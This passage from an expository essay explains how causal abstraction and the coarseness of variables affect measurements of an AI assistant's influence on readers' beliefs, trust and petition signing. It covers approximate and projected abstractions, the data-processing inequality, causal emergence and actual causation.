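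Finally, a **constructive abstraction** builds each coarse variable from a separate group of fine variables and drops any fine variables left over. Beckers and Halpern expect this definition to be the most useful in practice. Total trust satisfies it under the first accuracy equation, with C and D as one group and A as the other. Schooltink and Zennaro prove that a constructive abstraction is equivalent to a consistent abstraction in an alternative framework, which uses one map to group variables and further maps to merge their values.

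The definitions are easier to compare by what each one rules out:

| Definition | What it adds | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | The two routes agree under the chosen probabilities | Coarse models that get the allowed interventions wrong |
| Uniform transformation | The same for all probabilities | Unrelated models that agree by a choice of probabilities |
| τ-abstraction | The map determines which interventions match | The missing arrow from belief to signing |
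| Strong τ-abstraction | Every coarse intervention has a fine counterpart | Overlapping scores that no one can set separately |
| Constructive abstraction | Each coarse variable has its own group of fine variables | Coarse variables that share ingredients |

### Grouping variables and dropping them

Besides merging values, as in the trust example, a modeller can simplify a model by grouping variables while keeping every combination of their values. Instead of adding C and D, she could use one variable with four values: neither kind of trust, calibrated only, uncritical only, and both. Schooltink and Zennaro show that such grouping is consistent for interventions on whole groups, as long as the arrows between the groups do not form a cycle. However, she can no longer ask about C by itself.

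Coarsening a model of human states can easily create a cycle. In the petition model, attention affects belief and belief affects signing. If a platform combines attention and signing into a single engagement variable, then engagement affects belief and belief affects engagement. The fine model has no cycle because attention comes first and signing last. The platform could avoid the cycle by adding belief to the group, but then it would have no separate variable for belief.

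Dropping a variable is harmless if the coarse model still reflects its effects. Removing a mediator usually just merges the arrows into and out of it into one arrow. Removing a common cause is riskier. Xia and Bareinboim give the example of a cancer drug that requires two doses and works only for wealthy patients, who are also more likely to take both. Their coarse model drops wealth and combines the doses into one variable, which is 1 if the patient took both. It reproduces all the observed frequencies, including the recovery of about 85% of the people who took both doses. If doctors made everyone take both, the coarse model would still predict 85% recovery, but only 50% would recover, because 90% of the wealthy half and 10% of the other half would.

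The mistake was to assume that the background factors of treatment and recovery are independent. A corrected version keeps the two variables but lets a background factor affect both, and it gives 50%. Similarly, if an assistant tends to send the one-sided message to readers who already favour the charge, a model that omits the readers' leanings must let M and Y share a background factor.

### What the coarse model is used for

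The first cancer model correctly predicted what researchers would observe but not what would happen if they intervened. Xia and Bareinboim therefore define consistency separately for three kinds of question: what people will observe, what an intervention would do, and what would have happened to the same individuals under a different intervention. They prove that a model fitted to one kind will almost never answer the more demanding kinds correctly unless the modeller adds causal assumptions. A coarse model that predicts a platform's logs perfectly may still mispredict the effects of changing the assistant.

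The difference between the second and third kinds matters for influence measures because the same coarse variable can be sound for one measure and unsound for another. Suppose the assistant can write a one-sided message with statistics or with personal stories. Each version would get 40% of readers to sign, but not the same 40%. Merging the two versions into M = 1 doesn't distort the total effect on signing, because that effect compares averages. It does make the but-for test ambiguous. A reader who got the neutral message and did not sign might have signed after reading the stories but not after reading the statistics, so whether she would have signed under do(M = 1) depends on which version she would have received.

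### Approximate abstraction

Exact consistency is rare, and a small violation may not matter. Suppose accuracy is 60 + 12C + 8D. Then do(Trust = 1) gives 72 or 68, depending on whether C or D is the one equal to 1, and a coarse model that predicts 70 is wrong by at most two points.

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, argue that coarse models in science are generally approximate in this way. Their main example is a model of El Niño that reduced detailed maps of wind and sea temperature over the Pacific to a few states each, and predicted the effects of wind on temperature well but not perfectly. They measure such a model's error by comparing the results of the two routes, and the researcher chooses how to define the distance between coarse states. For example, a researcher might count errors about accuracy as serious and ignore errors about how often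 people consult the assistant.

The simplest measure is the largest error over all allowed fine interventions and all values of the background factors. If the model includes probabilities, one can instead average the error over the background factors and take the largest average across interventions. When small errors are acceptable, a variant uses the probability that the error exceeds some threshold. Schooltink and Zennaro also use the worst case, but they compare whole distributions, for which one could use the divergence from the first section. Under Beckers and colleagues' main measures, an error of zero means that the abstraction is exact.

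The intervention with the largest error may be one that nobody would carry out. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. No one who adjusts a thermostat intends this, and if the heater has a fan, the air will probably end up fairly even. So Beckers and colleagues average the error over an **intervention distribution**, which gives the probability of each way of carrying out a coarse intervention.

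This can change which coarse model is best. Return to A = 60 + 20C − 20D, where do(Trust = 1) gives 80 or 40, and suppose that 90% of attempts to raise trust to 1 produce calibrated trust. We can compare a coarse model that predicts an accuracy of 60 for Trust = 1 with one that predicts 80:

| Prediction for Trust = 1 | Worst error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 80 | 40 | 4 |

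A designer who knows how her assistant gains trust may reasonably prefer the second model, but a regulator who has to cover assistants that gain trust in other ways has more reason to look at the worst case.

The fine model is usually an approximation too, and coarsening it can shrink or enlarge its errors. If a fine model misclassifies calibrated trust as uncritical trust, its values for C and D are both wrong, but their sum is right. But if it puts a reader's confidence in the charge at 0.49 when the true value is 0.51, and the coarse model counts anything above 0.5 as belief, the small error causes the coarse model to misclassify the reader as a non-believer. Beckers and colleagues' bound on the combined error allows for both cases by multiplying the fine model's error by the largest ratio of a coarse difference to the fine difference that produces it.

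All these measures require a fine model for comparison, which researchers seldom have. Without one, researchers can still test a coarse variable by setting it in several ways. To test trust, for example, an experimenter could have the assistant cite its sources for one group of readers and use a warmer tone for another, adjusting both until the groups report the same trust. If the groups then differ in accuracy, total trust is not a sound predictor of accuracy, unless the sources or the tone affected accuracy other than through trust. If their accuracy is the same, total trust has passed one test, but a third way of gaining trust could still give a different result.

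### Averaging over the ways to intervene

In a later paper, Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, start from the observation that many useful simplifications clearly violate the abstract invariance condition, and that one often cannot check whether it holds. Their **projected abstractions** keep the ambiguous variable but treat an intervention on it as a random choice among the fine interventions it could stand for. Without hidden common causes, the probabilities are

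```
Pr(fine value x | do(coarse value v)) =
      Pr(x | x is one of the values merged into v, the causes of x)
```

In words, each way of reaching the coarse value gets the probability it would naturally have, given the things that normally cause it.

Their example is about insurance. Of two cheap plans, one pays out on 90% of claims and the other on 10%. At the first company, 80% of customers with a cheap plan have the one that pays 90% of claims, and at the second company only 20% do. A coarse model that records only whether a plan is cheap cannot determine the effect of do(plan = cheap) in general. It can give an average payout rate for each company, which is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at the first and 0.26 at the second.

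The result depends on the company even though we fixed the coarse variable. In the fine model, the company affects claims only through the plan, so the graph has no arrow from company to claim. The coarse graph needs that arrow because knowing the company helps predict which cheap plan the customer has. Xia and Bareinboim give rules for adding such connections. For example, if an ambiguous variable affects two outcomes, the coarse graph may need a background factor shared by those outcomes, because both depend on the detail that the coarse variable omits.

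The extra arrow can mislead someone who is measuring an AI's influence. Suppose that, among readers with Trust = 1, 75% have calibrated trust if the assistant displays its sources and 25% do if it doesn't. Under the second accuracy equation, do(Trust = 1) gives an average accuracy of 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70 with sources and 50 without. Displaying sources therefore has a direct effect of 20 points on accuracy in the coarse model, even though in the fine model it affects accuracy only by changing which kind of trust the reader has. Someone who took the coarse arrow literally might look for a way that sources improve accuracy without changing trust, but the direct effect appears only because the coarse model merges the two kinds of trust.

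With these additions, the coarse model answers every question at its level consistently, but only because do(Trust = 1) is defined on the assumption that whoever intervenes will produce the natural mix. Xia and Bareinboim acknowledge that other probabilities could be chosen. If the assistant displays its sources but developers raise trust by making it more flattering, the new trust may be entirely uncritical. Accuracy would then be 40, not the 70 that the projected model predicts. The assumption seems especially doubtful for an AI trained to increase trust, since the training may favour whichever kind of trust is easiest to produce. The assumption is safer when the intervention resembles what already happens, as when developers show an existing type of message to more people.

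### Interventions that shift a state without fixing it

So far each intervention has set a state to a value, but a conversation seldom fixes a belief this way. In the original petition example, 30% of readers remain unconvinced even after the one-sided message. A **soft intervention** replaces a variable's equation or distribution with a new one without fixing the variable's value. A projected abstraction already uses one, since setting the coarse variable to a single value amounts to drawing the fine variables at random from the values consistent with that coarse value.

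Soft interventions are ambiguous in the same way as hard ones. Suppose no reader trusts the assistant at first, so accuracy is 60, and a new version raises half of them to Trust = 1. Under the second accuracy equation, average accuracy rises to 70 if their new trust is calibrated and falls to 50 if it is uncritical. A survey would show the same change in trust in both cases.

An intervention on the share of readers who believe a claim can also be ambiguous, even when belief itself is a sound variable. In the petition model, a reader signs if she both believes that the charge works and wants its outcome, so do(B = 1) has a clear result for each reader. Take 100 readers, of whom 50 want the outcome. At first 40 believe, 20 of them among those who want it, so 20 sign. Suppose the assistant then convinces 30 more, raising belief from 40% to 70%. The number of signatures rises to 50 if all 30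 want the outcome, but stays at 20 if none of them do.

For a soft intervention, then, the coarse model needs a rule for how the new belief depends on the reader's other states, not just the average shift in belief. This rule may be the main thing to find out about an assistant that adapts to its users. Such an assistant might be most persuasive with people who already want what it recommends, or it might concentrate on persuading those who do not. Two assistants could therefore shift average belief by the same amount but produce very different numbers of signatures.

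## How does a coarser description change the measured size of an influence?

A coarse variable can meet every condition in the last section and still change how large the assistant's influence appears. Suppose a survey sorts readers by their view of the claim that the congestion charge would reduce traffic: strongly against, leaning against, leaning for or strongly for. After the neutral message, 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% of readers fall into these groups, in that order. After the one-sided message, 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% do.

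Suppose also that every reader wants less traffic, so she signs the petition if and only if she is on the "for" side. A belief variable with only two values, for and against, is then a sound abstraction of the four classes, because every way of putting a reader on the "for" side leads her to sign. But half the readers are for the claim after either message, so the message has no effect on this two-valued belief variable.

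The **total variation distance** measures how far apart two distributions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each class. For the four classes, this is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6. The table also lists the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the first section.

| Belief recorded as | After neutral (%) | After one-sided (%) | Total variation | Kullback–Leibler (bits) |
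|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four classes | 10 / 40 / 40 / 10 | 40 / 10 / 10 / 40 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Against or for | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong or leaning | 20 / 80 | 80 / 20 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Strongly for or not | 10 / 90 | 40 / 60 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

The last three descriptions all have two values, but one loses the whole difference, one loses half of the total variation distance and one loses nothing. The one-sided message pushes readers towards both extremes, so the amount lost depends on whether the description records how strong their views are.

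The total variation distance is also the largest difference that the message makes to the probability of any event one can describe with the recorded classes. Here that event is having a strong view, and its probability rises from 20% to 80%. One can still describe this event with the classes "strong or leaning", but not with "against or for".

### The data-processing inequality

These results follow a general rule, the **data-processing inequality**. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) explains it in plain terms: transforming data can only reduce one's ability to distinguish between two probability distributions. For the effect of a message m compared with a reference message m′, it means

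```
D( coarse outcome under do(m), coarse outcome under do(m′) )
     ≤  D( fine outcome under do(m), fine outcome under do(m′) )
```

Here D can be any f-divergence. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) notes that both measures in the table are f-divergences. An f-divergence takes the ratio of each outcome's probability under m to its probability under m′, applies a convex function f that is zero when the ratio is 1, and averages the results using the probabilities under m′. If we measure the total effect this way, coarsening the outcome can only shrink the effect or leave it unchanged.

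Merging two classes can't increase the measured influence, because it averages their ratios, and a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function's values. In the example, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 for "strongly for" and 0.1 / 0.4 = 1/4 for "leaning for". The merged class has a ratio of 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, which means no influence. But the two strong classes both have a ratio of 4 and the two leaning classes both have a ratio of 1/4, so merging each of these pairs doesn't change the measured influence.

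The choice of divergence affects how much merging classes reduces the measured influence. Suppose one class grows from 1% to 11% of readers, another grows from 40% to 50%, and a third shrinks from 59% to 39%. Merging the two growing classes leaves the total variation distance at 0.2, because both changes have the same sign. The Kullback–Leibler divergence falls from 0.31 to 0.12 bits, because the merger hides the elevenfold growth of the smallest class.

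The same inequality holds for random recording errors. *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* (2026) states it for any kernel, a rule that turns each true state into a recorded one with fixed probabilities. If a tenth of readers tick one of the four boxes at random, the total variation distance falls from 0.6 to 0.54. Random ticking at this rate reduces any such distance by a tenth, whereas the reduction from merging classes depends on the message's effect.

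The rule for recording beliefs must be the same after both messages, though. A one-sided message might lead readers to call their view "strong" when they would otherwise have called the same view "leaning". The survey would then show an influence on belief even if the message hadn't changed what they believed.

The inequality also concerns true distributions, not estimates from small samples. Suppose researchers record confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and have 30 readers per message. If the message has no effect and readers' scores spread evenly over the scale, most scores will appear in only one group or in neither. The estimated total variation distance will then average close to 0.8, although the true distance is zero. Coarser classes reduce this error, so an experimenter may have to miss some real influence to avoid reporting spurious influence.

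### Measures that can grow

Coarsening can enlarge the difference in average belief, which isn't a divergence. Suppose every reader's confidence in the claim is 0.49 after the neutral message and 0.51 after the one-sided one. The average rises by only 0.02, but if a survey counts anyone above 0.5 as a believer, the share of believers rises from 0 to 1. The total variation distance is 1 for both the confidence levels and the survey categories, because no value occurs after both messages. It would also be 1 if the message raised confidence from 0 to 1, since this measure doesn't depend on how far apart the values are.

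**Standardised effects** can grow too. A standardised effect is the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. Suppose a questionnaire has 25 items about the charge, and the message raises the average score on each item by 1 point. If each item has a standard deviation of 5, the standardised effect on one item is 1 / 5 = 0.2. If the items vary independently, the standard deviation of their mean is 5 / √25 = 1, so the standardised effect on the mean is 1 / 1 = 1.

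This fivefold increase doesn't violate the inequality, because the mean is a coarse description of all 25 items together rather than of any single item. If the scores follow normal distributions, the total variation distance between the two messages is about 0.08 for a single item and 0.38 for the mean. It is also 0.38 for the joint distribution of the 25 items, so averaging leaves the total difference unchanged. The increase is smaller if the items are correlated, as questions about one topic usually are. With a correlation of 0.3 between every two items, the standardised effect on the mean is 0.35.

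Coarsening a mediator but not the outcome can also increase direct effects, as happened with total trust in the last section. If only readers who are strongly for the claim sign, the message has no direct effect on signing in a model with all four classes. But among readers recorded as "for", 20% sign after the neutral message and 80% after the one-sided one, so in a model with the two-valued belief, the message has a direct effect of 60 percentage points for them.

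### Pooling people

Combining groups of people is another form of coarsening. Suppose half the readers drive and half cycle. Among the drivers, 30% believe the claim after the neutral message and 10% after the one-sided message, which they resent. Among the cyclists, belief rises from 50% to 70%. The total variation distance is 0.2 in each group, but across the whole readership 40% believe the claim after either message, so the distance is 0.

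A pooled survey drops the label "driver" or "cyclist" from each reader's record, so the data-processing inequality applies. *Fano's inequality for random variables* derives a general result, the joint convexity of f-divergences, which implies that the divergence for a pooled population is never larger than the average of its groups' divergences, weighted by group size. This requires the mix of groups to be the same among the readers of each message, as it is if the assistant chooses messages at random without adapting them to its readers.

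Dividing the readers into ever smaller groups would end with individuals, but the message's effect on an individual can't be measured, because no reader gets both messages under the same conditions. The distributions only limit how many readers the message affected. In the four-class example, the two strong classes grow by 30 percentage points each, so at least 60% of readers, and possibly all, would have been in a different class after the neutral message. With only "for" and "against", the figures are consistent with anything from nobody to everybody changing sides.

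Pooling can also make a small influence decisive for a group outcome. Suppose a message raises each reader's chance of signing a petition from 20% to 22%, and 10,000 readers decide independently. The total variation distance for one reader's signature is 0.02. The expected number of signatures rises from 2,000 to 2,200, with a standard deviation of about 40 in both cases. If the council debates any petition with at least 2,100 signatures, the message raises the chance of a debate from less than 1% to about 99%.

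As with the questionnaire, the fine description here covers all the readers jointly, so the inequality still holds. An assistant can therefore have little influence on any one person yet nearly determine what a population does. A regulator concerned about petitions or elections should measure the group outcome directly, because a small average effect on individuals doesn't show that the group effect is small.

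### From one message to many months

Time has a resolution as well. Suppose two assistants send a reader one message a day in favour of the charge. Each message from assistant A raises her confidence by 4 percentage points, and a fifth of the accumulated shift fades each day. Each message from assistant B raises it by only 0.2 points, but only 1% of the shift fades each day. If the shifts simply add up, the results are as follows (in percentage points):

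| When one measures the shift | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| After one message | 4 | 0.2 |
| After one session of five messages | 20 | 1 |
| After 30 daily messages | 20.0 | 5.2 |
| After 180 daily messages | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| 30 days after the last of 180 messages | 0.0 | 12.4 |

With daily messages, the influence of both assistants approaches the same limit of 20 points, which is the daily push divided by the share that fades each day (4 / 0.2 for A and 0.2 / 0.01 for B). In an experiment with one message, A's influence would appear 20 times as large as B's, but in a survey a month after the messages stop, only B's would be detectable. Multiplying the effect of one message by the number of messages would overstate both influences, giving 720 points for A and 36 for B after 180 days.

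Short experiments are also likely to miss an influence like B's. If readers' confidence has a standard deviation of 20 points, a standard experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the effect of one message would need about 390 readers per group for A and about 157,000 for B.

A coarse belief variable can hide slow accumulation for longer. If the reader starts at 40% confidence and the survey records only whether she is above 50%, A changes her recorded belief with its fourth message and B with its 69th. The survey would show no influence from B for the first 68 days.

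In all these cases, a measurement of a reader's beliefs at one moment is a coarser description than the full history of those beliefs. The data-processing inequality implies that the divergence at that moment can't exceed the divergence between the full histories. So finding no difference after six months doesn't show that the assistant had no influence earlier, when the reader may have signed the petition.

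### Causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has argued that a coarse model can carry more causal information than the fine model beneath it. If so, the inequality would seem to miss something important. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, bases the argument on **effective information**. This measure applies to a system with n states and fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next:

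```
EI = (1/n) × Σ D_KL( next state under do(s) ‖ average over all interventions )
```

The sum runs over all states s. Effective information is how much the result reveals, on average, about which state the system was set to, if each state is chosen equally often. It is high if each state reliably leads to a result that other states don't produce.

One of Hoel's examples has eight states. Each of the first seven leads to one of those seven at random, and the eighth always leads back to itself. The effective information is about 0.54 bits. If we merge the first seven states, the coarse model has two states, each of which always leads back to itself, and its effective information is 1 bit. Hoel calls such an increase **causal emergence**.

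Suppose an assistant can send eight messages. Seven are neutral and leave every reader doubtful, and one is one-sided and convinces every reader. If an experimenter sends each message equally often, a reader's belief carries 0.54 bits of information about which message was sent. If she instead chooses between "neutral" and "one-sided" equally often, the belief carries 1 bit about her choice. Each message has the same effect on readers in both cases, but the measured influence rises because she now sends the one-sided message half the time instead of one time in eight.

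The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, therefore calls the increase a normalisation issue. If we set the coarse states as often as the fine interventions imply, we set the merged state seven times in eight, and the coarse model also yields 0.54 bits. Under matched frequencies, the fine state always gives at least as much information about the future as the coarse state, because the fine state determines the coarse one.

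Hoel's defence draws on communication theory. The capacity of a noisy channel is the most information a sender can transmit by choosing how often to use each signal. Hoel compares a coarse model to an error-correcting code, which makes better use of a channel by avoiding signals that a receiver would confuse. Hoel also responds to the objection that the experimenter imposes the distribution, saying that nature too may intervene on a system with regular frequencies, some of which may match a coarse model.

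This defence shows how a coarse model can help an experimenter choose informative interventions. But an experimenter using the fine model could also send the one-sided message half the time and get the full bit, so coarsening doesn't add to what the assistant can do.

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, examine the consequences of Hoel's choice of distribution in more detail. Hoel defines an intervention on a coarse state as an equal mixture of interventions on the fine states within it, and then gives every coarse state equal weight. Eberhardt and Lee object that these weights need have nothing to do with the system, and they identify two problems:

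- Maximising effective information can merge states with quite different effects, which makes interventions on the merged state ambiguous. In one three-state system, it merges two states although the probabilities of their results differ by 0.8 in total, on a scale where 2 would mean no overlap.
- The result can depend on the order of operations. One can coarsen the states and then follow the system for two steps, or first work out the effect over two steps and then coarsen. In another three-state example, one order merges two states and the other merges none.

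If an assistant sends a reader a message every day, the second problem means that the best description of her beliefs could depend on whether researchers survey her daily or every other day. Eberhardt and Lee also point out that a channel's capacity describes how a sender ought to use it, which may not be how anyone does use it. Similarly, a high value of effective information would show that an assistant could influence beliefs a lot by choosing its messages well. To find out how much it does influence them, we need to know which messages it sends.

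We can measure the total variation distance between the effects of one particular neutral message and one particular one-sided message on the reader's beliefs without assuming how often the assistant sends either. Describing those beliefs more coarsely cannot increase this distance.

### The newer theory of causal emergence

Defenders of causal emergence responded by testing other measures of causation besides effective information. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), published in a journal as *Consilience in Causation* (2025), found increases at coarser scales across many measures and several intervention distributions. The one exception was overall effective information under the observed distribution, the case to which Aaronson's argument applies.

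Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, accepts that a theory of causal emergence shouldn't depend on a uniform distribution, as the original version did. The new version uses two quantities, each between 0 and 1. Determinism is high if each state has a predictable result, and specificity is high if different states have different results. The new measure is their sum minus 1. Hoel shows that it can increase under a coarser description even if the coarse frequencies follow from the fine ones.

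However, the new measure is the old amount of information divided by the logarithm of the number of states, so it can rise without any increase in information. Suppose a system has eight states in two groups of four, and each state leads at random to a state in its own group. Setting each state equally often gives 1 bit of information, and so does setting each group equally often. But the new measure rises from 1/3 to 1, because the divisor falls from log₂ 8 = 3 to log₂ 2 = 1. Hoel treats this type of system as a case of macroscale causation that the original theory failed to detect.

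We can apply the same division to the four classes of belief. If the assistant sends each of its two messages half the time, a reader's class provides 0.28 bits of information about which message she received. Recording only "strong or leaning" preserves all 0.28 bits. But dividing by the logarithm of the number of classes now gives 0.28 instead of 0.14. The figure doubles because the two-class description uses a larger share of its capacity, even though the message has no more influence than before.

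*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the new theory from a single sequence of increasingly coarse models to every possible way of merging a system's states. Even eight states can be merged in 4,140 ways. In one six-state system, the measure is 0.63 for the fine model, 0.13 for one coarse model and 0.84 for another coarse model with the same number of states as the first. Here too, the measure depends on which states are merged as well as how much merging is done.

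Jansma and Hoel say that earlier mathematical criticisms no longer apply. They still recommend treating the states at each scale as equally likely, since someone testing a light switch compares "up" with "down" and doesn't weight the positions by their number of atoms. That seems reasonable for a switch. Unlike the earlier work, however, their analysis includes coarse models that don't preserve the fine model's dynamics (they report that excluding these made no significant difference). Eberhardt and Lee's objection about ambiguous interventions is therefore still relevant.

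Work from 2026 hasn't settled on one measure. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) still uses effective information with uniform interventions, and separates the contributions of single causes from those that arise only in combination. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, define emergence as an improvement in a chosen property under a chosen coarsening. They conclude that no description is best for every property.

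Liu and Zhang also describe later versions of Hoel's approach that require the coarse states to predict the fine ones to a set accuracy. This safeguard would make it harder to merge very different states, but it can conflict with preserving an influence. After either message, someone who knows which side a reader is on can guess her class correctly 80% of the time, while someone who knows only whether her view is strong will be right half the time. A strict accuracy requirement could therefore favour grouping readers as "against or for", which hides the message's influence completely, over "strong or leaning", which preserves all of it.

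## How can adding, dropping or redefining a human state make an influence appear or vanish?

Choosing which human states to include in a model is separate from choosing how finely to describe them. The consequences of changing the list of states depend on how influence is measured. A total effect is defined in terms of only the AI's action and the outcome. A direct effect is defined in terms of every other variable in the model as well, so it can change whenever the list changes. The usual definition of an actual cause also depends on the whole list, but changes to the list affect it less predictably.

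### Routes that cancel

Consider a version of the petition example in which belief, attention and willingness to sign are all matters of degree. T is now how much thought the reader gives the charge, and more thought makes her more willing to sign. The one-sided message makes the charge look more effective, but it also makes the question sound settled, so she thinks about it less:

```
B = 0.5M + U_B
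T = −0.4M + U_T
Y = 0.8B + 1.0T + U_Y
```

Switching from the neutral to the one-sided message raises Y by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 through belief and lowers it by 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.4 through attention. The total effect is 0. What else a modeller finds depends on which of the two mediators she includes:

| Variables in the model | Total effect | Direct effect | Through belief | Through attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
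| M, Y | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| M, B, Y | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 | – |
| M, T, Y | 0 | 0.4 | – | −0.4 |
| M, B, T, Y | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

All four models correctly predict the interventions they can represent. The total effect is the same in each, because how switching the message affects Y doesn't depend on which variables a modeller lists in between. But the direct effect changes sign depending on which of those variables the model includes. A researcher who measures only belief would conclude that something else about the message discourages readers from signing, while one who measures only attention would conclude that something else about it encourages them.

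Direct effects can also change without any cancellation, as in the first section. If the message did not affect attention, its direct effect would be 0.4 in a model without B and 0 in a model with B.

A more sensitive measure of Y wouldn't reveal the two routes, because their effects cancel within each reader. The message in the first section, by contrast, convinced half its readers and provoked the other half. Here, every reader is exactly as willing to sign as she would have been after the neutral message, so the divergence is 0 and the but-for test detects no influence either.

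Researchers who infer causal graphs from data usually assume that such exact cancellations don't occur. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, calls this the causal faithfulness assumption, which says that variables are statistically independent only where the graph requires it. Without it, he notes, data could never show that a simple graph is right, because a more complicated graph with cancelling routes would always fit just as well. The assumption also has a mathematical justification, which is that in the common families of models, the coefficients that produce an exact cancellation have measure zero. This means roughly that coefficients drawn at random would never produce one.

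This justification is weaker for an AI system than it may seem, because a near-cancellation can be just as hard to notice. If the message raised belief by 0.45 instead of 0.5, the total effect would be −0.04. If readers' willingness to sign has a standard deviation of 1, a standard experiment would need about 9,800 readers per message to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, compared with about 98 for an effect of 0.4. The coefficients also may not be random, because a developer who keeps adjusting an assistant until it no longer changes the number of signatures could end up with one that raises readers' belief and reduces how much they think.

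The cancellation also depends on the message acting through both routes. If the city sends every household a leaflet that makes them all think equally hard about the charge, the message can no longer act through attention, so it raises willingness to sign by 0.4.

### The same states in other words

A modeller can also redefine the variables without changing how many there are. Suppose a recommender raises a reader's interest in left-wing items by 1 point and lowers her interest in right-wing items by 1 point. We could instead describe the reader by her total interest (left plus right) and her slant (left minus right). The recommender then leaves her total interest unchanged and raises her slant by 2 points.

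The two descriptions contain the same information, since her interest in left-wing items is half the sum of total interest and slant. But an auditor who allows a shift of at most 1.5 points in any one state would pass the recommender under the first description and fail it under the second. Measuring the shift with a divergence between the joint distributions avoids this problem. We can translate each pair of variables into the other, and by the data-processing inequality neither translation can increase the divergence, so the divergence is the same for both pairs.

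Redefining variables can also remove a cancellation. Suppose the time a reader spends on the site depends only on her total interest. In the left–right description, the recommender affects her time through two routes, which cancel. In the description that uses slant and total interest, the recommender changes only her slant, which has no effect on her time, so there are no routes to cancel. Defining a "readiness" variable equal to 0.8B + T removes the cancellation between belief and attention in the petition example in the same way.

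An intervention that is simple in one pair of variables can be complicated in another, which makes it hard to call one pair real and the other artificial. Spirtes gives an example with two particles whose positions along a line are independent. He replaces the positions with two new variables, twice the first position plus the second and the first plus twice the second. These mixtures have a correlation of 0.8, although neither causes the other and they have no common cause. Moving one particle changes both mixtures, and changing one mixture while keeping the other fixed requires moving both particles.

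Redefining variables can also change the causal graph. In another of Spirtes's examples, the graph has a single arrow from one variable to another. After a similar redefinition, each new variable depends on the other once the system has settled, and their background factors are correlated. When Spirtes wrote, no known method could reliably recover a graph with both features from data. A researcher who starts with awkward variables may therefore fail to find a structure that would be easy to find with better ones.

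We have a good reason to prefer positions as the variables for particles, because the particles are in different places and we can push one without touching the other. Spirtes doubts that this reason carries over to psychology, where the traits belong to the same person in the same place. He also points out that nobody knows in advance whether a law, a drug or a therapy changes one variable at a time. One drug might lower only LDL cholesterol, while another lowers total cholesterol and leaves the difference between LDL and HDL unchanged. Recommenders could differ in the same way. One that shows more political items of every kind mainly changes total interest, and one that replaces right-wing items with left-wing ones mainly changes slant.

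Keeping only one of the new variables, such as slant, can also make an intervention ambiguous. A 2-point rise in slant could be 2 more points of interest in left-wing items, 2 fewer in right-wing items, or 1 of each, and these may have different effects on what a person reads or how they vote. Randomisation doesn't solve this and, as Spirtes observes, nothing in a randomised experiment would reveal the problem. The experimenter would get a clear estimate of the effect of raising slant in one particular way, and might mistake it for the effect of slant in general.

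### Which advice did she act on?

Questions about actual causes are more sensitive still. The first section left open how to treat a backup cause, such as a friend who would have persuaded the reader to sign if the message hadn't. The best-known answer is the Halpern–Pearl definition. In the version that Halpern (2018), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, uses, an event is an actual cause of an outcome in a given model if it passes four steps:

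1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. We can divide the model's variables into those on the causal route from the event to the outcome and those off it, and find values for the off-route variables under which the outcome would not have happened without the event. Halpern calls such a hypothetical setting a contingency.
3. With the event in place, the outcome still happens under that contingency. It must also happen if we apply the contingency to only some of the off-route variables, and if we return any on-route variables to the values they actually had.
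4. No smaller part of the event passes the first three steps by itself.

Step 2 is the but-for test, except that some of the surrounding facts may be changed. Step 3 restricts those changes so that they can reveal an effect of the event without creating one. Step 4 excludes irrelevant additions to the cause. Without it, "she read the message and sneezed" would count as a cause of her signing whenever "she read the message" did.

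Now suppose the assistant sends the one-sided message (M = 1), and the reader signs after reading it. An hour later, a friend calls and also urges her to sign (F = 1). Either the message or the call alone would have persuaded her, so neither passes the but-for test.

The simplest model has variables for the message (M), the friend's advice (F) and her signature, and she signs if M = 1 or F = 1. Both the message and the advice are actual causes, because her signature depends on each one when the other is set to 0. The model doesn't represent which reached her first, so they have the same role in it.

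To include this information, we can add MP, which is 1 if the message persuades her, and FP, which is 1 if the friend does:

```
MP = M
FP = F and not MP
Y  = MP or FP
```

The message is still a cause, again because her signature depends on it when F = 0, but the friend's advice no longer is. To make her signature depend on the friend, we have to suppose that the message didn't persuade her. But under step 3 we can return FP to its actual value of 0, since the friend didn't persuade her. With no message and FP = 0, she doesn't sign even though the friend urged her to, so his advice fails the test. Adding two variables has made his influence vanish. If he had called first, a different pair of equations would have removed the assistant's influence.

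Halpern and Hitchcock discuss the same structure using two children who throw rocks at a bottle. They conclude that anyone who claims that one event was the cause and not another needs a variable whose value depends on which one was the cause. In a shooting case, it might be the side from which the bullet entered. For the petition, it could be the time of the signature, if she signed before the friend called. If she heard both arguments before signing, the time doesn't help, and it's much less clear what evidence would give us the values of MP and FP.

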